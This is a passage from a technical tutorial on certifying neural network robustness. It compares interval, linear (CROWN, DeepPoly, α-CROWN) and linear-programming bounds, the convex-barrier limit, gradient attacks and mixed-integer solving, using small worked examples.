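Computing the intermediate bounds takes much longer. The first hidden layer's bounds come directly from the input box, but every neuron in a later hidden layer needs two backward passes, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. A network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons needs 8 × 200 × 2 = 3,200 backward passes for these bounds, compared with nine for the margins of a ten-class classifier. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as an outer forward pass with a backward pass inside each step.

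According to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network with m layers of n neurons. Bounding n quantities in the last layer alone takes on the order of mn³ operations, because each of about m steps multiplies two n by n matrices. CROWN repeats this for every layer, which adds another factor of m. The passes for neurons in the same layer are independent, and *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) runs them in parallel on a graphics card.

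A faster option is to compute the intermediate bounds with IBP and use backward substitution only for the margins. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced this method, CROWN-IBP, for use during training. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced LBP, which is also faster. It stores linear bounds in terms of the inputs for every layer, so backward substitution for each new layer goes back only one step. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than the square of that number.

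On a normally trained digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured these average times per image on one graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.011 |
| LBP | 0.027 |
| CROWN | 0.25 |

CROWN can run out of memory before it runs out of time. In one set of experiments, it needed more than 12 gigabytes for a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. The shortcuts save time and memory but widen the intermediate bounds, which makes the triangles larger in every later layer.

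### Choosing the lower line

Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses the same pair of lines but works forwards through the network. It represents a layer's values as a zonotope, writing each value as a centre plus multiples of "noise symbols", which are variables between −1 and 1 that several neurons can share. Every unstable ReLU adds one new symbol for the position between its two lines. The lines must be parallel for the result to be a zonotope, and the DeepZ paper proves that the slope u/(u − l) gives the smallest area among all parallel pairs that enclose the ReLU.

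CROWN and DeepPoly do not require parallel lines, and choose the lower slope that encloses the least area. With lower line λz, the enclosed region is the triangle plus two extra pieces. To the left of zero, the line runs below the ReLU and adds an area of λl²/2. To the right, it adds (1 − λ)u²/2. The total is

|l|u/2 + (λl² + (1 − λ)u²)/2

This area is linear in λ, so it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. Slope 0 gives u(u − l)/2 and slope 1 gives |l|(u − l)/2, so slope 1 is better when u is larger than |l| and slope 0 is better when u is smaller. For a range from −1 to 3, the area is 2 with slope 1, 3 with Fast-Lin's slope of 3/4, and 6 with slope 0, compared with 1.5 for the triangle.

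Baader and colleagues describe DeepPoly and CROWN as mathematically identical, but as originally published, CROWN uses slope 1 when u equals |l| and DeepPoly uses slope 0. This difference can change the verdict. In the network with two hidden layers, slope 0 for a1 and a2 led to a bound of 0.5. Slope 1 widens the intermediate bounds of b1 and b2 and leads to a bound of exactly 0, which is not enough to prove the input safe.

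Both unstable neurons of the small classifier are ties, since their pre-activations range from −2 to 2. The margin against class 2 is 0.5 + a1 + a2 − x1, after replacing a3 with x1 + 1. The coefficients of a1 and a2 are positive, so both neurons get their lower lines, and with the same slope λ for each the bound is

0.5 + λ(x1 + x2) + λ(x1 − x2) − x1 = 0.5 + (2λ − 1)x1

With slope 0 this is 0.5 − x1, and with slope 1 it is 0.5 + x1. Both have a minimum of −0.5. With Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2, the x1 terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. DeepZ represents a1 as (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e1/2 and a2 as (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e2/2, where e1 and e2 are the new noise symbols. The margin becomes 1.5 + (e1 + e2)/2, whose minimum is also 0.5.

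| Method | Lower slope | Bound against class 1 | Bound against class 2 | Certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | none | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CROWN | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin and DeepZ | 1/2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| True minimum | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The last column gives the largest radius each method certifies. CROWN's bounds are 2.5 − 3ε against class 1 and 0.5 − ε against class 2, and its class 2 bound is the same as IBP's. So although CROWN is much tighter against class 1, it certifies no larger radius than IBP. At the full radius of 1, all the methods return "unknown".

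Area does not explain these results, because when u equals |l|, every slope encloses the same area, which here is 4. Area describes a single neuron, but the bound depends on how the lines of all the neurons add up. Slope 1/2 happens to cancel the −x1 that a3 contributes.

Fast-Lin can also be the looser method, so neither rule is always better. For the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) with x between −3 and 1, CROWN and DeepPoly use slope 0 and get the exact minimum, 0.5. Fast-Lin uses slope 1/4 and gets a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

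### The first comparisons

The area rule increased the average certified radius in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared the radii that Fast-Lin and CROWN could certify on 100 test images, skipping misclassified ones. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average ℓ∞ radius rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the average time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. Across two large networks and three measures of distance, the increase in average radius ranged from 19% to 26%. These averages do not determine how many verdicts change at a fixed ε, because an image moves from "unknown" to "verified" only if ε lies between its two certified radii.

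In the DeepZ experiments on a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved the same share of images robust as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. On a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97% of cases at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. That network had been trained to be verifiable, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks. DeepZ slows down as ε grows because more neurons become unstable and each one adds a noise symbol.

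Singh and colleagues reported that DeepPoly was more precise than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. They also used it to prove robustness to image rotations by dividing the range of angles into small intervals and verifying each one. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding, unlike Fast-Lin.

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) ranks DeepPoly among the most widely used verifiers of its kind, and CROWN is the basis of many leading ones. CROWN also handles activation functions such as tanh, if suitable lines bound them above and below. Zhong and colleagues combined CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs so that a company can show that its network is robust at an input without revealing the weights. Their system handles networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, and it takes five minutes to produce a proof and ten seconds to check one.

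### When linear bounds are looser than intervals

If x ranges from −1 to 3 in the earlier example, 0.5 + ReLU(x), IBP finds the exact minimum, 0.5, because it uses 0 as the ReLU's lower bound. The area rule selects slope 1, so CROWN's lower bound is 0.5 + x, which has a minimum of −0.5. Fast-Lin's lower bound has a minimum of −0.25. Both linear methods give looser results than IBP here because their lower bounds on the ReLU fall below 0 when x is negative.

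Lyu and colleagues worked out when this can happen. They proved that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which all the lines are horizontal. For an unstable neuron, the lower line is 0 and the upper line is u. They also used an earlier result that moving a line closer to the activation function over the whole range never loosens CROWN's final bound. CROWN's upper line is never above u within the range, so it is at least as tight as IBP's. A lower line of slope 0 is the same as IBP's, while one with a positive slope is closer to the activation function for positive z but farther from it for negative z. CROWN is therefore never looser than IBP if it uses slope 0 for every unstable neuron, but there is no such guarantee with the area rule.

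The difference can be very large on networks trained to have tight interval bounds. Lyu and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with IBP and tried to verify it at ε = 8/255. This table gives the percentage of test images that each method failed to prove, including misclassified images:

| Method | Area rule | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10 | 70.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66 | 70.01 |
| LBP | 100 | 70.05 |

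IBP does not use these slopes, so its result is the same in both columns. With the area rule, the average lower bound on the margin was −12 for CROWN-IBP and about −246,000 for LBP, compared with 2.1 for IBP. With slope 0, CROWN-IBP and LBP were both slightly better than IBP, as the theorem implies. Lyu and colleagues could not run full CROWN on this network because it needed more memory than the graphics card had.

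The improvement over IBP was small because most neurons in the IBP-trained network were inactive over the whole input region, and CROWN and IBP use the same lines for those neurons. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of neurons were unstable. The linear methods gave bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP on this network, and the area rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0. The best rule therefore depends on how the network was trained.

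The bounds from all of these rules are sound, so a verifier can compute several and keep the largest for each margin. For the small classifier, this gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin against class 2, but still −0.5 against class 1. Optimising the lower slopes separately for each margin would not improve the class 1 bound, because its calculation uses only upper lines.

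## Optimising the linear bounds and the best they can reach

The lower line under an unstable ReLU is sound for every slope from 0 to 1, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the highest bound on the margin it is trying to prove, instead of choosing them by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, which later papers call α-CROWN. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), the two best verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, both use it.

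The search makes one of the small classifier's two bounds exact and leaves the other at −0.5. Better slopes or intermediate bounds would not raise the second bound, because −0.5 is the best that any method that relaxes each neuron separately can reach.

### Tuning the lower slopes

α-CROWN gives each unstable neuron its own lower slope α. For any given slopes, backward substitution produces a linear lower bound L(x, α) on the margin, and the verifier looks for

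max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every α between 0 and 1

The inner minimum is that of a linear function on a box, which has a one-line formula, so a program can compute how it changes with each slope. The verifier then uses gradient ascent, moving the slopes at each step in the direction that raises the bound and resetting any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Every step produces a sound bound, even if a poor search leaves it loose, so the verifier can stop at any time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* points out that DeepPoly is the special case with no steps.

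For the small classifier's margin against class 2, slopes α1 and α2 give the linear bound

0.5 + (α1 + α2 − 1)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2

and its minimum over the box is

0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|

DeepPoly uses slopes of 0 and CROWN uses slopes of 1, and both give a bound of −0.5. Starting from DeepPoly's slopes, raising both by 0.1 increases the bound by 0.2, but raising only one leaves it unchanged. Raising both five times gives α1 = α2 = 1/2, where the bound equals the true minimum of 0.5. Fast-Lin's rule happened to give the same slopes. The bound against class 1 stays at −0.5 because it uses no lower lines.

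The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For the earlier example 0.5 + ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 3, slope 0 gives the exact minimum and slope 1 does not. For 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x on the same range, slope 1 gives the exact minimum, 0.5, and slope 0 gives −2.5. A verifier therefore gets tighter bounds by using separate slopes for each margin. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, also keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds.

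### Slopes also change the intermediate bounds

In a deeper network, the slopes also affect the margin through the limits on the inputs to later neurons. The earlier network with two hidden layers had neurons b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and b2 = ReLU(a1 − a2) and the margin 5 − b1 − b2. The backward pass from this margin uses only upper lines. But the upper line of b2 depends on the limits of a1 − a2, and the passes that compute those limits use the lower lines of a1 and a2.

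Suppose that all these lower lines have the same slope s. For s of at least 1/2, the computed limits of a1 − a2 are −(1 + 2s) and 1 + 2s, and the bound on the margin is 1 − s. Reducing s from 1 to 1/2 narrows the limits to the true range, −2 to 2, and raises the bound from 0 to 0.5. Gradient ascent can find this improvement if the program differentiates through the intermediate bounds as well as the final pass. (In this network, a verifier could also get it by computing IBP limits and keeping the tighter of the two results, since IBP gives −2 to 2 directly.)

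Optimising through the intermediate bounds makes the search harder because the final bound is no longer a simple function of the slopes, and gradient ascent may stop before it reaches the best slopes. The search can also loosen an intermediate bound if that temporarily helps the margin, which may make more neurons unstable and loosen later layers. Luna prevents this by always using the tightest limits found so far for each neuron.

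Such details can change the result. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, running both for 20 steps at the same learning rate. On ordinary processors, Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five of 11 benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two. On a benchmark of networks that approximate controllers, the average width was 43.4 with Luna and 48.5 with auto_LiRPA. Two implementations of α-CROWN can therefore give different verdicts on the same input.

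### How early errors compound

Loose limits in one layer cause further errors in the next. Suppose that the small classifier's margin against class 1 becomes the pre-activation of another neuron:

c1 = ReLU(2.5 − a1 − a2)

This pre-activation lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the neuron is always active and its ReLU changes nothing. Linear bounds with the best slopes give a range from −0.5 to 2.5. (With slope 1, the upper limit would be 4.5.) The verifier therefore treats the neuron as unstable and puts the usual upper line over it. When the pre-activation is 0.5, the line is at 5/6, which is too high by 1/3. For any always-active neuron with a negative computed lower limit l, the line is too high by

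|l|(u − z)/(u − l)

at pre-activation z.

To see how this error combines with others, add a second neuron c2 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and let the output be 3 − c1 − c2. Since c1 + c2 is always 2.5, the output is 0.5 for every input. The verifier finds that a1 + a2 lies between 0 and 3, so it treats c2 correctly as a1 + a2. It replaces c1 with its upper line, and the output's lower bound becomes

0.5 − (a1 + a2)/6

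The true maximum of a1 + a2 is 2, so the line over c1 lowers the bound by 1/3. The verifier then computes an upper bound on a1 + a2 and again gets 3 instead of 2, which lowers the bound by another 1/6. The final bound is 0, so the verifier returns "unknown" for a network whose output is the constant 0.5. If the verifier could establish that the pre-activation of c1 is never negative, it would replace c1 with 2.5 − a1 − a2, the a1 and a2 terms would cancel, and the bound would be exact.

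Salman and colleagues list this effect among the main sources of looseness and warn that it can be a particular problem in very deep networks and in recurrent ones, which apply the same layer many times.

### Keeping the whole triangle

α-CROWN uses one lower line per neuron, although the triangle relaxation has two, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. A linear program can keep both. Its variables are the inputs and every neuron's pre-activation z and output a. Its constraints are the input box, the affine equations between layers, and the three triangle inequalities for each unstable neuron. A solver then finds the smallest margin that satisfies all of them.

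For the small classifier, the linear program's minimum against class 1 is still −0.5. At the input (1, 0), the pre-activations of a1 and a2 are both 1. The upper line z/2 + 1 allows each output to reach 1.5, which makes the margin 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.5. In the real network both outputs are 1 and the margin is 0.5. The program cannot go below −0.5, because the upper lines add up to x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The intermediate bounds cannot be tightened to raise this minimum, since the limits −2 and 2 are already exact.

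α-CROWN matches the linear program here, and this is no coincidence. If a verifier multiplies a ≥ z by α, multiplies a ≥ 0 by 1 − α and adds them, it gets a ≥ αz, the lower line of α-CROWN. Choosing a slope is thus a way of choosing how much weight each of the triangle's two lower sides gets. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best lower bound that anyone can derive by adding up weighted constraints equals the program's minimum. Given the same intermediate bounds, α-CROWN with the best slopes therefore gives the same result as the linear program, without a solver. Xu and colleagues put its running time at one or two orders of magnitude below that of solving the linear program.

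α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program. The program treats the intermediate bounds l and u as fixed numbers, because making them variables would put products of variables into the constraints and make them nonlinear. α-CROWN can improve l and u as it optimises. In the network with two hidden layers, the linear program's minimum is 0 when it uses the intermediate bounds that CROWN computes with slope 1, because its constraints allow b1 = 3 and b2 = 2 at the input (1, 1). α-CROWN starts from the same bounds and reaches 0.5.

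α-CROWN is still limited by the triangle relaxation. In the test that Xu and colleagues plotted, a new linear program built from the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN. The tightest version solves linear programs for every neuron's bounds, layer by layer, and then for the margins. α-CROWN cannot beat it, because the linear programs already give the best bounds that the triangles allow at every layer.

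### Choosing a method for the intermediate bounds

This table compares the methods on three second-layer pre-activations from the examples above. All the linear methods start from the exact limits of the first layer.

| Method | Work per neuron | a1 + a2 | a1 − a2 | 2.5 − a1 − a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Part of one forward pass | 0 to 4 | −2 to 2 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | Two backward passes | −2 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
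| DeepPoly, slope 0 | Two backward passes | 0 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| α-CROWN | Two backward passes per step | 0 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Triangle linear program | Two linear programs | 0 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| True range | | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

α-CROWN and the linear program do no better than DeepPoly here because slope 0 happens to be the best choice for all six limits. In general, α-CROWN improves on fixed slopes, and the linear program is at least as tight as α-CROWN.

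α-CROWN needs far more computation when it optimises the intermediate bounds jointly with the margins than when it keeps them fixed. The earlier network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons needs 3,200 backward passes for its intermediate bounds. Joint optimisation repeats all of them at every step, so 20 steps take 64,000 passes, not counting the work of computing gradients. Keeping the intermediate bounds fixed and optimising only the slopes for nine margins takes 180 passes over 20 steps, but gives up the improvement that raised the bound from 0 to 0.5 in the network with two hidden layers.

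Luna avoids some of this work by running IBP first and skipping the backward passes for every neuron that IBP proves stable. This helps most on networks whose interval bounds are fairly tight. On a graphics card, Luna averaged 13 seconds per instance and auto_LiRPA averaged 25 on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters.

With linear programs, the nine-layer network needs 3,200 optimisations instead of 3,200 matrix passes. The programs also grow with depth because each one includes all the earlier layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that this approach scales badly to deep and large networks. The programs for neurons in the same layer are independent, so Salman and colleagues solved them in parallel on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. They also tested a compromise that computes the intermediate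 bounds by backward substitution and solves linear programs only for the margins.

### A limit for layer-by-layer methods

Salman and colleagues proved that the triangle linear program limits how tight the bounds from a large class of verifiers can be. The class covers methods that replace each activation layer with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, given limits on the pre-activations. It includes IBP, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and α-CROWN. For a ReLU layer, the tightest such bounds are the sides of the triangle.

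These are primal methods, which relax the network and look for the smallest margin in the relaxation. Dual methods instead replace constraints with penalties in the objective for violating them. The minimum of the new problem is a lower bound on the original minimum for any choice of penalties, so the verifier searches for the penalties that give the highest bound.

A dual method can start from the relaxed network or from the original one. Starting from the original looks more promising, because the method then never replaces a ReLU with a triangle. Salman and colleagues showed with two theorems that it makes no difference:

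1. The best dual bound for a relaxed network equals the relaxation's true minimum. This requires the upper and lower bounds on each activation to have a finite Lipschitz constant between l and u, which means that their steepness has a limit.
2. The best dual bound for the original network equals the best dual bound for its tightest layer-wise relaxation. This requires the activation layers to be non-interactive, meaning that no pre-activation affects more than one output of the layer.

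ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet both conditions. Max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window of neurons, also meets them if the windows do not overlap.

We can see why the second theorem holds by looking at a single neuron. Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the objective splits into separate terms for the neurons. For each ReLU, the method minimises a linear function of the pair (z, a) over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the smallest convex set that contains it, which for this graph is the triangle. The dual method therefore gets the same answer as if it had used the triangle.

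The theorems imply that, for the small classifier, no method in this class can prove a bound above −0.5 against class 1, however it chooses its lines or Lagrange multipliers. They do not establish how loose the triangle relaxation is on trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured this separately and found that the linear program's bounds were usually only modestly tighter than those of faster methods.

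Several kinds of verifier fall outside the theorems. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, which changes the limits l and u. Exact solvers do not relax the network at all. Some verifiers bound the network's Lipschitz constant instead of relaxing its activations. Others relax several neurons together, either with semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation, or by treating a ReLU layer and the affine layer before it as a unit. A verifier outside the theorems does not necessarily give a tighter bound. For example, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron.

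The limit comes from relaxing neurons separately, not from convexity itself. In the small classifier, a1 + a2 never exceeds 2, so it also never exceeds 2 in the smallest convex set that contains all the values the network can take. Minimising the margin against class 1 over that set would give exactly 0.5. Minimising a linear objective over such a set always gives the exact answer, so it is as hard as verification itself. Later papers call the limit the single-neuron convex barrier, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extended it to relaxations that join several neurons.

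### No network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds

Unlike IBP, the triangle relaxation can be exact for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With x between −1/2 and 1/2, the upper lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are x/2 + 1/4 and −x/2 + 1/4. They sum to 1/2, the true maximum of |x|.

Baader and colleagues proved a more general result for convex functions of one variable that consist of n straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer can compute any such function by adding one ReLU at each of the n − 1 points where the slope changes. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ different networks, or 1,024 for 11 pieces. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. If every lower line has slope 0, only one network of this kind has exact bounds, apart from a special case in which two ReLUs share the function's lowest point.

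With two inputs, the triangle fails on a very simple function, max(x, y). The obvious network for it is y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

This reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1. Since max(x, y) never decreases as either input grows, evaluating it at the upper corner of any box gives the exact maximum.

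Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. Their proof has three steps:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. So there is a point on the line x = y with a small square around it in which every ReLU either stays on one side of zero or switches exactly along that line.
2. Inside this square, a much simpler network, consisting of a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), computes the same function. Its triangle bounds are at least as tight as those of the original network.
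3. To compute the maximum, the simpler network has to be y + ReLU(x − y). On a square with side s centred on the line, its upper bound is too high by s/2, so the original network's bound is too high by at least as much.

The margin against class 1, 2.5 − x1 − max(|x1|, |x2|), has the same weakness because it contains a maximum of two variables. Where both inputs are positive, the same proof works with x1 + max(x1, x2) in place of the maximum. Rewriting the classifier as a different ReLU network with the same margin would therefore still leave its triangle bounds loose on some boxes.

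As with IBP and |x|, the theorem rules out only exact bounds. The earlier construction with nearly exact interval bounds also has nearly exact triangle bounds, because the triangle is tighter than intervals. The errors in the maximum example are proportional to s, so they also shrink with the box.

### Geometric and functional loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the looseness of bound propagation into two parts. Geometric loss comes from enclosing a layer's possible pre-activations in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from replacing the ReLU expression with a linear function whose minimum over that set is lower.

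α-CROWN encloses each layer's pre-activations in a box, given by the intermediate bounds. Chiu and colleagues point out that on a box, for any weighted sum of ReLUs, some choice of slopes gives a linear function with the same minimum as the sum. In this sense, α-CROWN has no functional loss, and its remaining looseness is geometric.

The small classifier's margin against class 1 shows what this means. Write z1 and z2 for the pre-activations of a1 and a2. Both lie between −2 and 2, and on this box the smallest value of −a1 − a2 is −4, at the corner (2, 2). The upper lines replace −a1 − a2 with

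−(z1 + z2)/2 − 2

which also has a minimum of −4 at that corner, so there is no functional loss. But this corner lies outside the diamond that the pre-activations actually fill, where −a1 − a2 never falls below −2. A verifier that knew this could use the constant −2 as its lower bound and prove a margin of 0.5. α-CROWN cannot use that constant, because it would be wrong at the corner. The function it uses instead falls to −3 on the diamond, which gives the familiar bound of −0.5.

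Functional loss is defined for one layer at a time, so the slopes without functional loss are not always the best ones for the whole network. For the margin against class 2, the relevant sum is a1 + a2, whose minimum on the box is 0. Slope 0 gives this minimum exactly, but the resulting margin bound is −0.5. Slope 1/2 replaces the sum with (z1 + z2)/2, whose minimum on the box is −2, yet it gives the exact margin because it cancels the −x1 from the third neuron. α-CROWN optimises the final margin rather than each layer's functional loss, so it selects 1/2.

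Geometric loss can be much larger when the input region is a Euclidean ball. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, reduces this loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid. However, it takes its slopes from α-CROWN's family, which suits boxes. Unless the ellipsoid is centred at zero, these slopes may not make full use of the smaller set, so some functional loss can return.

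## Finding out whether an unknown input is safe

When a verifier returns "unknown", either the input is safe and the bound is too loose to prove it, or the input is unsafe and the verifier has not produced a counterexample. A tighter bound can help only in the first case.

The verifier still returns "unknown" for the small classifier because the best linear bound against class 1 is −0.5. The checks below start with the one that needs the least compute, and a user can stop as soon as one determines whether the input is safe.

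### Attacking the input

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the input region, computes the gradient of the margin, and moves each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin. It then moves any coordinate that has left the region back to the edge. It repeats this for a set number of steps, then restarts from another random point. If the margin is zero or less at any point it reaches, that point is a counterexample and the verdict is "falsified".

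For the small classifier's margin against class 1, suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.5) with a step of 0.5. The margin there is 1.8, and it falls as either input grows. The first step reaches (0.7, 1), where the margin is 0.8. The second step would leave the square, so PGD projects the point back to the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 0.5, the minimum over the square.

Restarts matter even in this tiny network. In the left triangle of the square, a1 and a2 are both inactive and the margin is 2.5 everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. A random starting point has a one in four chance of landing there, so the chance that ten starts all land there is about one in a million.

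A failed attack does not prove that an input is safe. In the unsafe version of the small classifier, with 0.8 added to the score y1, the margin would still be a constant 1.7 across the left triangle, so PGD started there would have no gradient to follow. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured such failures by comparing PGD with an exact solver on four versions of a convolutional digit classifier, each trained for a different ε. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors for 4.11% of test images, and the exact figure was 4.38%. At ε = 0.4, PGD found errors for 39.22%, compared with an exact 48.98%, so it missed about a fifth of the unsafe images. PGD was most likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one was almost ε away.

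More steps and restarts make PGD less likely to miss a counterexample, but it can still miss one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of small vision transformers whose designers discarded every image for which PGD found a counterexample using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 steps per image. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find.

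Attacks are still worth running first because they take little compute. In an experiment with 512 digit images at ε = 0.1, *Veriphi* (2026) reports that attacks found counterexamples for 40% of the images, which then needed no verification. The average time per image fell from 1.21 seconds with α-CROWN alone to 0.22 seconds with attacks run first.

### Comparing the attack with the bound

If the attack fails, the smallest margin it found is still useful. Call it A, and call the verifier's lower bound B. The true minimum m lies between them, and

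A − B = (m − B) + (A − m)

The first term on the right is the looseness of the bound, and the second is the amount by which the attack fell short. For the small classifier's margin against class 1, A is 0.5 and B is −0.5, so the true minimum is between −0.5 and 0.5. These two numbers alone do not show whether the input is safe. Against class 2, A and B are both 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.5.

A, the smallest margin the attack finds, also caps the margin that any sound verifier could prove. If A is only 0.001, a slightly better relaxation is unlikely to prove the input safe. A small improvement in the bound would be enough if A is 5 and B is −0.1.

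*SDP-CROWN* (2025) makes this comparison over a wide range of ℓ2 radii, averaging over 90 margins from ten images. Tightness matters only at radii where the attack's margin is positive, since there is nothing to prove at larger radii. α-CROWN's bounds were extremely loose in almost all cases, especially on a large convolutional network for CIFAR-10. These averages show how loose a method's bounds are overall, but diagnosing a failure requires A and B for the specific margin that failed.

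### Searching for the two radii

A user can also search for the largest ε at which the verifier proves the input safe and the smallest ε at which the attack finds a counterexample. Smaller regions lie inside larger ones, so the input is safe at every radius up to the first value and unsafe at every radius from the second value upwards. The distance to the nearest counterexample lies between these two values.

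For the small classifier, the radius is 0.83 for α-CROWN and 1.25 for the attack, and the chosen ε of 1 lies between them.

Where ε falls in this range indicates how much improvement a proof would need. If ε is just above the certified radius, a few more optimisation steps may be enough. If it is just below the attacked radius, even an exact solver may take a long time, and a stronger attack may show that the input is unsafe.

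### Finding where the precision is lost

If the attack keeps failing and the bound stays negative, a user can examine the network's neurons. They can start by counting the unstable ones in each layer, because these are the only source of error in linear bounds.

Some of these neurons may be unstable only because their computed bounds are loose. To find them, a user can run the network on many inputs from the region, including the points that PGD visited, and record the range of each pre-activation. The true range contains the recorded range and lies within the computed one. A neuron may be stable if its computed range includes zero but its pre-activation never changes sign in the samples.

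For example, the earlier neuron c1 = ReLU(2.5 − a1 − a2) has computed pre-activation limits of −0.5 and 2.5, but no sample would give a value below 0.5. The next test is to replace one layer's limits with tighter ones and recompute the margin. In the network that outputs 3 − c1 − c2, exact limits for c1 raise the bound from 0 to 0.5, so this layer accounts for all the lost precision.

The same test does not help with the small classifier, because the bounds on its two unstable neurons are already exact. Samples near the corners would confirm this by producing pre-activations close to −2 and 2.

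Salman and colleagues ran a version of this test on larger networks, using a greedy method with fixed lines and the two linear programming methods described earlier. One solves linear programs only for the margins, and the other, the full linear program, also for the intermediate bounds. The table shows the average ℓ∞ radius that each method certified on ten MNIST images, for networks trained on adversarial examples:

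| Hidden layers | Greedy | Linear program for margins only | Full linear program | PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 neurons | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 |
| 9 of 100 neurons | 0.0194 | 0.0211 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 |
| 9 of 500 neurons | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |

In the largest network, solving the margins exactly raised the certified radius by 6%, and tightening the intermediate bounds raised it by another 30%. In the network with two hidden layers, tighter intermediate bounds made no difference. The searches with linear programs stopped at a precision of 5% of the greedy radius, so differences of that size mean little. Even with the full linear program, the attacked radius of the largest network was 4.5 times the certified radius.

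To save time, Tjeng and colleagues first compute interval bounds, as Luna does, and then solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still unknown. On one digit classifier, this cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image.

### Solving small cases exactly

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues used it to describe a ReLU network exactly. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, with the constraints

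a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0, which is the inactive case of the ReLU. If δ is 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0, which is the active case.

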